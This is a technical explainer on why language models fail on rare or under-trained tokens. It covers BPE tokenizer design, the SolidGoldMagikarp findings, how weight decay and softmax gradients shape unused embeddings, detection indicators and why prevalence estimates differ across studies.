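# Why language models fail on rare tokens: tokenizer design, training data coverage and the available fixes

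## What is a rare-token input, and what goes wrong when a model meets one?

Before a large language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and passes the model a number for each one. Developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before the model's training begins. In current models it holds roughly 30,000 to 260,000 entries. Most entries appear very often in the training text, but some hardly appear at all, which leaves the model little or nothing from which to learn what they stand for. A rare-token input is an input that contains one of these rare entries. Given such an input, a model may answer about something else, fail to copy the string, or produce garbage.

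### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

The problem became widely known in early 2023, after Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found it by accident while working with OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes their method for generating prompts that make a language model produce a chosen word. The method relied on the fact that a model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and that tokens with related meanings tend to have vectors close together. To see how far this held, they sorted the vectors into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. They kept finding the same few odd tokens instead of typical members of the clusters. These included "cloneembedreportprint", " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", where the leading space is part of the token.

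Web searches turned up nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

They then wrote twelve variants of the request to repeat a string and ran them on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. With many of the odd tokens, the answers still varied. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the model sometimes called the user a jerk and sometimes said it didn't know what the user was talking about. With other tokens, it claimed not to have heard the question, produced unrelated words, or spelled out long strings of letters one by one.

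Rumbelow and Watkins prompted a model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary to find out how many behaved like this. Pattern matching on the answers ruled out all but a few thousand, and a second pass with ChatGPT left 374. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The merely confused ones are often the ends of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website" and "ignty" into "sovereignty". The division is a loose working judgement, but it may reflect more than one underlying problem.

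Many of the strange tokens also had vectors close to the centroid, the average position of all 50,257 vectors. A technical follow-up by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, reported that this pattern held for the smallest GPT-2 model and for GPT-J, a model from a different developer that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. In the largest GPT-2 model, however, the strange tokens tended to lie as far from the centroid as possible. One explanation the follow-up suggests is that these vectors had barely moved from their starting values, which may differ from model to model.

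The follow-up also contains a cleaner test of copying. Each prompt showed three strings with their repetitions, then a fourth string for the model to repeat.

| Model | Odd tokens repeated (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

The last column shows that the models copied random letters and digits nearly as well as English words, or better. Such strings are about as unfamiliar as text can be, so unfamiliarity alone does not cause the failure. The failure depends on what the tokenizer does with the text before the model receives it.

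### How text becomes numbers

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To train one, a program splits a sample of text into single characters or bytes. It counts which two neighbouring tokens occur together most often, merges that pair into a new token, and adds it to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. The program saves each merge as a rule, in order. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into the smallest units and applies the merge rules, earliest first, until none fits.

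Take a toy tokenizer with six merge rules and give it the word "include":

| Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | i · n · c · l · u · d · e |
| i + n | in · c · l · u · d · e |
| c + l | in · cl · u · d · e |
| u + d | in · cl · ud · e |
| cl + ud | in · clud · e |
| in + clud | includ · e |
| includ + e | include |

A real tokenizer works the same way but has tens of thousands of rules. The model receives only the single token "include", even though the tokenizer built "includ" along the way and keeps it in the vocabulary. If the writer misspells the word as "includng", the last rule, which joins "includ" and "e", no longer applies, and the model receives "includ", "n" and "g".

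The model then looks up each number in a table with one row for every vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is entry 43453, and the model's only information about it comes from row 43453 and the surrounding text. The number 43453 doesn't indicate that the string begins with an S or contains the word "Gold", so the model has to learn such things from training text in which the token occurs. A nonsense string doesn't have this problem, because the tokenizer breaks it into several short tokens that the model has learned well.

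The tokenizer must be built before the model, because the embedding table needs a row for each vocabulary entry and the training text must be converted to token numbers. BPE counts pairs, so a modest sample of text is enough to train the tokenizer, while the model adjusts its weights over a vast amount of text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the whole problem to this disconnect between tokenizer training and model training. Ideally the tokenizer's sample resembles the model's training text, but nothing enforces that. Many developers instead reuse a tokenizer from an earlier model, a habit that Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*. Unless somebody checks, the vocabulary can then contain entries that never occur in the new model's training text.

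### Under-trained, untrained, unreachable, glitch

An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn it. Land and Bartolo call a token "untrained" only when there is clear evidence that it never appeared in training.

An unreachable token is an entry that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. The test is to turn the token into text, encode that text again, and check whether the same token comes back. Land and Bartolo attribute most unreachable tokens to configuration errors or to clashes between learned tokens and hand-added ones. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens were unreachable. The test does not work for partial UTF-8 tokens. UTF-8 is the standard way of storing characters as bytes, and these tokens hold only some of the bytes of a character, so they cannot be turned into text on their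 own.

The term "glitch token", which caught on in online discussion after the 2023 posts, is best reserved for a token on which a model visibly fails, whatever the reason. The number of glitch tokens depends heavily on the test. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, to spell it, or to give its length in characters. By that standard, each of ten models fails on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo typically find 0.1% to 1%. They select the 2% of entries whose embeddings look most suspicious, use prompts that would make the model almost certain to output the token if it were normal, and confirm only those entries to which the model gives a probability below 1%.

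Spelling and counting account for only part of this gap. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, Tang and colleagues found 11,733 entries that failed the repetition task alone. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in the Llama 3 model of the same size, whose vocabulary also has 128,256 entries. The restriction to the top 2% does not seem to explain much either, because when Land and Bartolo tested the whole vocabulary of OLMo, an open model, the number of confirmed tokens rose only from 175 to 191. The main difference is probably that Tang and colleagues count an entry after a single inexact copy, while Land and Bartolo count it only if the model has almost no chance of giving the right answer. Many entries in the larger count are therefore unlikely to be severely under-trained, so the label "glitch token" does not by itself show that an entry is under-trained.

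All these terms concern single vocabulary entries, but a model can also fail on a rare sequence of common tokens, which is a different fault. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 sometimes responded to a short prompt of ordinary words by writing what looked like the rest of the user's message. The words in that prompt are among the most common in English, so a shortage of training on any one token is an unlikely cause, although Tang and colleagues cite the case as a sign that glitch tokens persist.

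### Two explanations and a product

One explanation for under-trained tokens is that the tokenizer's vocabulary includes entries that rarely appear in tokenized text. The "includ" of the toy example is a real case. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) found " includ" in the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen models, along with " delet" and " tremend". Such strings are frequent while BPE is still learning its merges, but once the vocabulary also contains " include", " including" and " includes", the tokenizer rarely uses the fragment by itself. Sun and colleagues call these entries merge residues and classify between 4% and 10% of the English-alphabet entries in six widely used tokenizers as residues. If this explanation is right, training on more ordinary text helps little, because the tokenizer encodes nearly all of these strings as part of longer tokens.

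The other explanation is that the vocabulary entries were reasonable but the training text failed to cover them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) argues that glitch tokens occurred too rarely in the training corpus to form stable embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had made a similar guess in 2023, that OpenAI drew the vocabulary from web pages that its more heavily curated training text left out.

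Land and Bartolo's survey offers some support for the second view. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, but their developers trained them on different text. Out of 999 candidates in each model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in the largest GPT-2, 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. All three models share a vocabulary, so the vocabulary alone cannot explain the difference. The models also differ in size and design, however, so this evidence is only suggestive. The survey also found many fragments like " includ", so its findings do not consistently favour one explanation.

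A defender of the first explanation can reply that a tokenizer which does not fit the model's training text is a badly chosen tokenizer, and that the blame belongs there after all. Argued in this way the matter becomes partly verbal. It is more useful to ask, for a given token, where the missing occurrences went. A simple product helps:

**training count = string count × emission share**

The training count is how often the token appears in training. The string count is how often the token's characters occur in the training text, however the tokenizer splits them. The emission share is the fraction of those occurrences that the tokenizer encodes as that token, rather than as part of a longer token or as some other combination of tokens. By definition, the emission share equals the training count divided by the string count, provided the string occurs at least once.

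A model may rarely meet a token either because its characters are rare in the training text or because the tokenizer seldom encodes them as that token. Suppose a model met two tokens 100 times each. The first is a word fragment whose characters occur ten million times in the training text, but the tokenizer emits the fragment as its own token only once in every 100,000 occurrences. The second is a username that occurs 100 times, and the tokenizer encodes it as a single token each time. The model has had equally little practice with both. The likely cause for the fragment is the vocabulary, because the tokenizer uses other tokens for nearly all of its occurrences. For the username, the tokenizer works as intended, but the training text hardly mentions it.

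An unreachable token has an emission share of zero, however much text contains its characters. Both factors are probably low for " TheNitrome", which Land and Bartolo list as a fragment of the longer token " TheNitromeFan", because few texts mention the name and the tokenizer tends to emit the longer token when they do. If a text never contains the string, the share is undefined for that text and has to be measured on another.

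Sun and colleagues use a ratio similar to the emission share. They divide a token's own occurrences by the sum of those occurrences and the occurrences of the longer tokens built from it. Unlike the emission share, their ratio leaves out the places where the tokenizer splits the same characters differently.

In OLMo, Land and Bartolo found that the signs of under-training in a token's embedding vary smoothly with how often the token appears in the training data, over ten orders of magnitude. Any cut-off below which a model is expected to fail on a token is therefore to some degree a choice.

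### Recent cases

Models newer than GPT-3 also fail on rare tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (January 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese company, was asked to repeat 70,698 of its roughly 128,000 vocabulary entries, twice each. The rest, many of them Chinese, were left out because they were too awkward to decode. The model repeated "CHANTABILITY" as "MERCHANTABILITY", a word that appears in countless software licences. The string "CHANTABILITY" must therefore be common in the training text, and the model probably fails on it because the tokenizer rarely produces it as a separate token. The model repeated " Nameeee" as arrows, emoji and other symbols, and when asked who "John Nameeee" was, it gave answers that included John McCain and John the Baptist.

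The token "kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and is a sensible vocabulary entry for encoding that language. DeepSeek-V3 tended to read it as other words beginning with K, or as something to do with temperature. The author links the temperature readings to Cebuano Wikipedia, where the word often appears in that context. If so, the model had learned a little about the token, but not enough to read it reliably. For a few other non-English entries, such as "referentziak", the model's readings looked close to random, and the author guesses that the training text contained few or no instances of them. Outsiders cannot check this without DeepSeek's training data.

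Few people would type any of these strings by chance, but programmers know "fortawesome" from the package names of a popular icon library. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues showed a model that describes the icon library when the user writes "fort awesome". Without the space, the tokenizer produces a glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. The answer is fluent, and a user who doesn't know the library has no reason to doubt it. Tang and colleagues do not report how often either spelling occurred in the training text, so the example could fit either explanation.

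Glitch tokens are mostly harmless in everyday use. Tang and colleagues found one in 1.9% of test items across four standard benchmarks and ten models, and in 7.6% of the items in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. In 489 cases they could replace the token with an equivalent sequence of other tokens, and this changed whether the answer was right in only seven of them. Failures are more common when the answer depends on the token itself. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and gave the model three tasks for each token: answer a question about an entity with the string in its name, copy a sentence that contains it, and complete a piece of code that uses it as an identifier. The model failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

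## What happens inside a model to a token it rarely saw in training?

Before training, a token's embedding is a row of small random numbers, which gain meaning only from training text. Most large models keep two such rows for every token. They look up the input row when the token appears in the text, and use the output row to score the token as a candidate for the next position. If a token never occurs in training, its two rows end up in different but predictable states, so researchers can find under-trained tokens by inspecting the rows, without seeing the training data.

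### The input row

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the model reads a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and predicts every token from the ones before it. The training program then calculates a gradient for each number in the model, which tells it how the prediction error would change if that number rose slightly. It moves the number a little in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate, written η, controls the size of the move. Many developers also use weight decay, written λ, which shrinks every number by a small fraction at each step so that none grows without limit. With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, one step changes an input row as follows:

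**new row = (1 − ηλ) × old row − η × update**

If a token is absent from a batch, its input row has no influence on the predictions, so the row's gradient is exactly zero. The optimizer computes each update from recent gradients, so the update for a token that never appears is zero at every step, and only weight decay changes the row, by shrinking it. After T steps at a constant learning rate η with weight decay coefficient λ, the row's length is its starting length multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T.

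If η is 0.00015 and λ is 0.1, each step multiplies the row by 0.999985. The row shrinks to 22% of its starting length after 100,000 steps, and to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of that length after a million. Without weight decay, it would stay at its random starting value throughout training.

Rare tokens fall between these extremes and well-trained tokens. At the same settings, the vector for a token that appears once every 1,000 steps loses only 1.5% of its length between appearances, while the vector for one that appears once every 100,000 steps loses 78%.

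Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the formula in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* by training four small models whose vocabularies included 500 entries that never occurred in the training text. The models differed in whether they had separate input and output rows and whether weight decay applied to the embeddings. In the model with separate rows and weight decay, all 500 input rows shrank by a factor that matched the prediction to five significant digits, while the output rows kept their normal size. No row shrank towards zero in the other three models.

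They then examined OLMoE, a model whose training text is public. It has 251 input rows with a length below 10⁻⁶. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, whereas every token that did occur had a row between 0.11 and 0.60 long. The sample covers less than a hundredth of a percent of the text used in training, so a token's absence from it is only weak evidence that the token never occurred in training. The row lengths are better evidence. In 250 of the 251 rows, they lie between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², close to what the formula gives for OLMoE's published learning rates. The lengths vary by about 1.6%, which is also the spread expected among the rows' random starting vectors, so apparently only weight decay ever changed these rows.

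The exception is a row with a length of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, which may belong to a token that appeared early in training and then never again. A row starts shrinking again after each appearance of its token, so its length depends on when the token last appeared as well as how often. At OLMoE's highest learning rate, the row of an absent token halves about every 17,000 steps, or roughly 73 billion tokens of text. A token that is merely uncommon will not produce a near-zero row, so such a row points to a token that was missing for most or all of training.

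### How developers apply weight decay

Developers differ in how they apply weight decay to embeddings. Land and Bartolo noticed this when input rows that should have been near zero were not. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two open models built with the same software, were trained with decay applied only to weights used in the current step, so the row of an absent token stays at its low starting value. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay. Version 1.7 was trained with weight decay on the embeddings, and its rows for untrained tokens are close to zero.

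Even without weight decay, a difference in length can develop because the other rows grow. OLMo 2's developers exempted its input table from weight decay to keep training stable. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, found that the typical size of an entry in that table rose from 0.020 at the start to 0.068 after 40,000 steps and 0.153 after 300,000. In such a model, the row of a token that never occurred would still be at 0.020, less than one-seventh of the typical size. Whether this gap is useful depends on the size of the starting values. For the first OLMo, Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows instead.

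| Treatment of embeddings | Input row of a token that never occurs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rows, decay at every step | Shrinks towards zero | OLMo v1.7, OLMoE |
| Separate rows, decay only when used | Stays at its low starting value | GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
| Separate rows, no decay | Stays at its starting value while others grow | OLMo 2 |
| One shared row for input and output | Moves with the output gradient | GPT-2, Gemma, Command R |

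### The output row

The output row of an absent token has a different history, because the model scores every vocabulary entry at every position. Let h be the hidden state, the vector that the model has computed for a position by its last layer, and let wᵢ be the output row of token i. The token's score is the dot product of the two:

**zᵢ = h · wᵢ**

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

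**pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)**

If the correct next token is c, the error is the negative logarithm of its probability:

**L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)**

Differentiating L with respect to zᵢ gives pᵢ from the logarithm of the sum, and a further −1 if i is the correct token. Writing yᵢ for 1 when i is correct and 0 otherwise, the result is pᵢ − yᵢ. Since zᵢ changes with wᵢ at the rate h, the gradient for the whole row is

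**∂L/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h**

The gradient of the loss with respect to token i's row in the output matrix is the predicted probability pᵢ minus the target, times the hidden state h. When token i is correct, the factor pᵢ − 1 is negative and training pulls the row towards h. When another token is correct, the factor is pᵢ and training pushes the row away from h. A token that never occurs in training is never correct, so training only pushes its row away.

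Each push is weak. In a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, each token starts with a probability of about 0.00002, so it takes around 50,000 pushes to match the strength of a single pull. But a batch contains millions of positions, and the pushes do not fully cancel. Suppose the hidden states at two positions are (2, 1) and (2, −1). If an absent token has probability p at both, its row moves in proportion to −p × (2, 1) and then −p × (2, −1), for a total of −p × (4, 0). The second coordinate cancels, leaving only what the two hidden states have in common. The same hidden states push the rows of all other absent tokens, which have similar probabilities, so these rows move in nearly the same direction.

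Researchers had described this drift before anyone linked it to glitch tokens. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) summarises earlier work that traces it to the softmax, which keeps updating rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) explains that infrequent tokens therefore cluster together, whatever their meaning or grammatical role. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) connects the same process to token embeddings in general becoming more similar, which makes it harder for the model to learn how words are related.

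The drift is useful because it keeps unused tokens from being chosen. Land and Bartolo suggest that the shared direction works like a constant, with the model including a fixed vector in its hidden states so that rows pointing away from that vector always get very low scores. GPT-2 gives some support to this idea. It adds a fixed vector to every hidden state just before scoring, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that its longer output rows tend to point more strongly against that vector, which lowers their scores. Many of these long rows belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens from the 2023 list. Many tokens on that list never occur in a nine-billion-token version of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

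### When one row does both jobs

Some models save memory by using a single table for input and output (tied embeddings). A never-seen token then gets no gradient from the input side but still gets one from the output side at every step, so its row does not fade to zero. In a survey of 291 published models, Liu and colleagues looked for input rows below 10⁻⁶ that belong to tokens the tokenizer can actually produce. They found some in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 with tied ones. The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words, Mongolian words in Cyrillic script, and markers that separate the turns of a chat.

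An unused token's tied row can have normal length even though training has only moved it in a direction that makes the model less likely to predict the token. The rows of other unused tokens have the same direction, so when the model later reads one of these tokens, little in its vector distinguishes it from the others.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested in 2023 that the vectors of the strange tokens barely moved during training. That could be right for the input vectors of GPT-J, which has separate input and output embedding tables. It is less likely for GPT-2, which uses one table for both, because the output gradient would have moved even the vectors of tokens that never occurred in training.

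When a model has separate input and output tables, a token's two rows can differ greatly. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input rows, and 92% of them had an output row at least 0.3 times as long as the median. Conversely, a marker that opens every document appears constantly as input, but the model never has to predict it, so only its input row is well trained.

### Two ways to find suspicious rows

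Land and Bartolo used these mechanics to develop two indicators of undertrained tokens. For a model with separate input and output tables, they measure the length (norm) of each token's input row. A shorter row is stronger evidence that the token was undertrained. This method doesn't require knowing in advance which tokens are unused.

For a model with tied embeddings, they use direction. They begin with a few tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later, or single-byte tokens for the byte values F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text. Averaging the output rows of these tokens gives a reference vector u. They then calculate how far each row w points away from it:

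**cosine distance = 1 − (w · u) / (length of w × length of u)**

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A small distance means the row has drifted in the same direction as the unused tokens. Length would be a poor guide, since the rows of GPT-2's glitch tokens tend to be long.

All the rows in a table may share a common component, which would make every token look similar to u. This component doesn't affect predictions, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Land and Bartolo had seen very similar rows in Google's Gemma models, so they tried subtracting the average row, and separately tried removing the main direction of variation. Neither correction consistently found more under-trained tokens. In Gemma 2B, for example, the uncorrected method led to 3,161 confirmed tokens,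 subtracting the average row led to 3,310, and removing the main direction led to 2,889.

The direction method requires somebody to supply the list of unused tokens. Developers who train their own model can plan for this by adding dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, as *MUTANT* (2025) did.

### Do the indicators work?

A token with an odd-looking row may still be one that the model handles well, so Land and Bartolo check the candidates by prompting. The first prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, shows about twenty identical trials with the token, and stops where the next copy should begin. The second imitates an assistant that explains phrases and always starts by restating the phrase. The third just repeats the token several times. The model generates three tokens for each prompt, and the researchers record the highest probability it assigns to the right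 token at any of the three positions. They confirm a token as under-trained only if this probability is below 1% for all three prompts.

The test is deliberately easy. A model that can barely recognise a token may still copy it after twenty demonstrations, so a failure is strong evidence of a defect.

In OLMo v1.7, the indicators tracked the training counts and also picked out most of the tokens that failed the prompts. Land and Bartolo confirmed 191 such tokens, and 175 of them were among the 993 candidates, the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious input rows. They found the other 16 by testing the rest of the 49,575 tokens. About 18% of the candidates failed, compared with 0.03% of the remaining tokens.

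These figures justify using the indicator to narrow the search, but it cannot replace the prompts, since more than 800 of the 993 candidates passed. Failures were concentrated among the tokens ranked most suspicious, so the cutoff depends on how severe a defect one wants to catch. The figures also come from only one model, with one treatment of weight decay.

Prompting can misclassify tokens in both directions. In AI21's Jamba model, the token that marks the start of a text has a clearly trained embedding, and the model reads it without difficulty. But when asked to produce the token, the model gives it a probability of about 10⁻⁸, so the 1% rule would count it as under-trained. A model with a strong preference for English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. Land and Bartolo also acknowledge that some tokens pass their strict test and still cause errors in ordinary use.

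When a model's weights are secret, researchers can examine only its behaviour. In one study, researchers asked such models to reformat a Python list of supposed passwords, which included suspect tokens, without changing a single character. They found the suspect tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by examining open models with the same tokenizer. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

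### From the embedding to the later layers

An unchanged input row and a nearly zero one affect the layers above differently. Most current models rescale a vector before each layer processes it, dividing it by the typical size of its entries, with a small floor that prevents division by zero. In an example where the entries start at about 0.02 and the floor is 0.001, if weight decay shrinks the row to 22% of its original size, its entries are around 0.0044. This is well above the floor, so rescaling restores the vector to nearly full strength, and the layer receives a strong signal that is still mostly random. If weight decay shrinks the row to 3 × 10⁻⁷ of its original size, its entries are about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The floor limits the enlargement to a factor of 1,000, so the layer receives practically nothing.

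In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer contains an attention component, which gathers information from earlier positions and adds it to the current one. Liu and colleagues show that a near-zero vector in the middle of a text returns to normal size after the first layer. But its new content comes from the neighbouring tokens and carries little information about the token at that position. This may be why a model can respond to a glitch token with a fluent answer about something else.

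Newer models that replace some attention layers with other mechanisms recover more slowly from a near-zero token vector. In the replacement layers, the current token's vector controls how much stored information from earlier text passes through, and a near-zero vector lets through almost none. Liu and colleagues followed one such token through Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, an Nvidia model with seven of these layers before its first attention layer. The token's vector started with a length of about 7 × 10⁻³⁶, had grown to only 0.0085 just before the attention layer, and reached 7.1 just after it.

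The same weakness can disrupt later training. The gradient for a near-zero row in Nemotron becomes so large that it overflows the number format that standard software uses to measure gradients. The software then sets every gradient in the batch to zero. When Liu and colleagues trained the model further on Telugu text, this happened on 19.8% of steps.

A glitch token still affects the model's computation in deep layers. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) compared the activations (the intermediate values a model computes) of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on prompts with glitch tokens and with an equal number of normal tokens. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values must shift to match another. The two groups differed more in deeper layers. Within a layer, the gap was larger in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, than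 in the attention outputs.

This pattern fits the account above. Attention can fill a position with information from its neighbours, but the MLP can only transform what is already at that position. *GlitchProber* (2024) uses similar differences to detect glitch tokens, by recording attention scores and MLP values for a small labelled sample and comparing other tokens against them.

However, activation differences do not show what caused a failure. Fan and colleagues selected their glitch tokens because the model had failed to repeat them. The model's activations must differ somewhere between a wrong answer and a right one, whether the cause is too little training or something else. Only a comparison with the tokens' training counts or the state of their embeddings could distinguish between these causes.

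### Why estimates of prevalence differ so much

Land and Bartolo's figures are usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, but they range from under 0.01% in Jamba to 1.6% in Qwen1.5 32B. Tang and colleagues, who test only behaviour, report much higher figures, from 11.86% to 19.50%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced that test in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and give its length, and found 7,895 glitch tokens. Some look like the strange strings of 2023, but others are ordinary. GPT-3.5 Turbo misspelled "hierarchy", and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 said "Bitmap" has seven characters when it has six. Their table of symptoms even includes GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word, which suggests that the model understood the word.

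Li and colleagues also counted how often the glitch tokens occur in three collections of chat data. They made up between 0.9% and 6.7% of all tokens, depending on the model and the collection. At least some of them must therefore have been very common in training, even though chat data differs from the text on which a model is first trained and a few strings may be common in one and rare in the other.

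A model can use a common token correctly and still fail to spell it. It can learn the spelling only from text that reveals the token's letters, such as misspellings, hyphenated forms or lists of letters. Ordinary sentences show how "hierarchy" is used but not that it has nine letters.

Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space of Llama 2, as expected if many of them were under-trained. Their detection tool, which searches for such clusters, found an average of 63.2% of the glitch tokens across eight models. The search method may explain some of the misses, but the result is also consistent with a sizable share of glitch tokens having normal embeddings.

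In the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested, between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens fail only the length task. Each model passes this task for at least 80% of its vocabulary, so Tang and colleagues reasonably argue that the failures are not just due to a general inability to count. But the failing tokens were not necessarily rare in training, because the text that reveals a token's length may be scarce even when the token is common.

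If a failure to repeat is the only criterion, the glitch rate in the ten models is still between about 7% and 10%. Two more pairs of closely related models show how much then depends on whether a single wrong copy is enough:

| Model | Study | Criterion | Failing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in all prompts | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Fan and colleagues | One wrong copy | 4,743 |
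| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in all prompts | 53 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Fan and colleagues | One wrong copy | 1,020 |

Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2% of candidates, and the chat versions have had extra training, so the pairs are not perfectly matched. But extra training on conversations is unlikely to have ruined more than 4,000 embeddings in Llama 2. More plausibly, most of these tokens fail under one particular wording and would pass after twenty demonstrations. Fan and colleagues nevertheless call glitch tokens "essentially untrained", citing Land and Bartolo, whose test confirmed only a small fraction as many tokens.

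Severely under-trained tokens may make up only a small share of the tokens that models fail on. If 1% of a vocabulary is severely under-trained, the top of Land and Bartolo's usual range, and 12% fails at least one of the three tasks, the bottom of Tang and colleagues' range, then at most roughly one failing token in twelve is severely under-trained. The two studies used different models, and milder under-training probably accounts for further failures, so the true share of failing tokens that are under-trained could well be higher. Measuring it would require comparing the longer lists with training counts, as Land and Bartolo did for OLMo. For many of the tokens that current studies call glitches, there is no evidence yet that the model saw them too rarely.

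## How does tokenizer training create tokens that text rarely uses?

Byte-pair encoding keeps each token it creates, even if the token is rarely used after later merges build longer tokens from it. According to the tokenizer explanation, this leaves many vocabulary entries under-trained.

### A worked example

Suppose a tokenizer's text sample contains "include" 100 times, "includes" 40 times and "including" 60 times, and every word starts out as single letters. The most frequent pair is "i" and "n", with 260 occurrences, because "including" contains it twice. Several pairs then tie at 200. A suitable choice among them gives the six rules of the earlier toy tokenizer, followed by three more:

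| Merge | New token | Count of the pair | Separate uses of "includ" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | 260 | – |
| 2 | cl | 200 | – |
| 3 | ud | 200 | – |
| 4 | clud | 200 | – |
| 5 | includ | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | include | 140 | 60 |
| 7 | ing | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | including | 60 | 0 |
| 9 | includes | 40 | 0 |

After the fifth merge, "includ" is a separate token in all 200 words. The sixth merge makes 140 of these tokens part of a longer token, and the eighth does the same to the other 60. The string still occurs 200 times in the sample, but its emission share has fallen from 100% to zero.

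If the text also contains the earlier misspelling "includng", the finished tokenizer emits "includ" once. The string count rises to 201, so the emission share is 1/201, or about 0.5%. A model trained on this text would receive the token "include" 100 times and the token "includ" once.

BPE cannot drop the fragment, because the rule for "include" needs "includ" as its first half. *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020) explains that when three tokens nearly always occur together, BPE must join two of them before it can attach the third, and the intermediate pair stays in the vocabulary as a "junk" token. Sometimes a fragment is useful for only one merge step. In the Qwen tokenizer, Sun and colleagues found the Chinese idiom 莫名其妙 ("confusing") at entry 115135. Entry 115134 is its first three characters, which never stand alone in Chinese.

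### Do residues exist apart from a mismatch in the data?

Merge residues, the fragments left over when shorter tokens are merged into longer ones, occur even when tokens are counted in the same text that trained the tokenizer. Shao (2026) counted them this way in *Pruned BPE*. In vocabularies of 8,000 to 18,000 entries, between 0.9% and 2.9% of the learned tokens fell below Shao's cut-offs, which ranged from 20% to 40% of the count of the last pair merged. These tokens included "ecause" and "vironment". In the one vocabulary Shao examined closely, all 419 such tokens were components of longer tokens that remained in use.

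Whether a fragment counts as a residue can vary between tokenizers. The fragment "ournal" was a residue in one of Shao's tokenizers but not in another, which had a different training text and vocabulary size.

Two studies found signs of under-training in such fragments. Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, trained an English–German translation model with ordinary BPE. The tokens that their modified algorithm would have removed were mostly infrequent and had short input rows, the usual sign of under-training. Examples from their vocabularies include " Chicag" and "roprietary". *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports a similar pattern for program code. Some of the tokens with signs of under-training came from a single code repository, but "perty", "verride" and "urrent" came from many. These are pieces of "property", "override" and "current", which programmers write constantly,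 so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the under-training.

### Two criteria for finding residues

To find residues in an existing tokenizer, Sun and colleagues first encode a large text and calculate a ratio for each token t:

**R(t) = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)**

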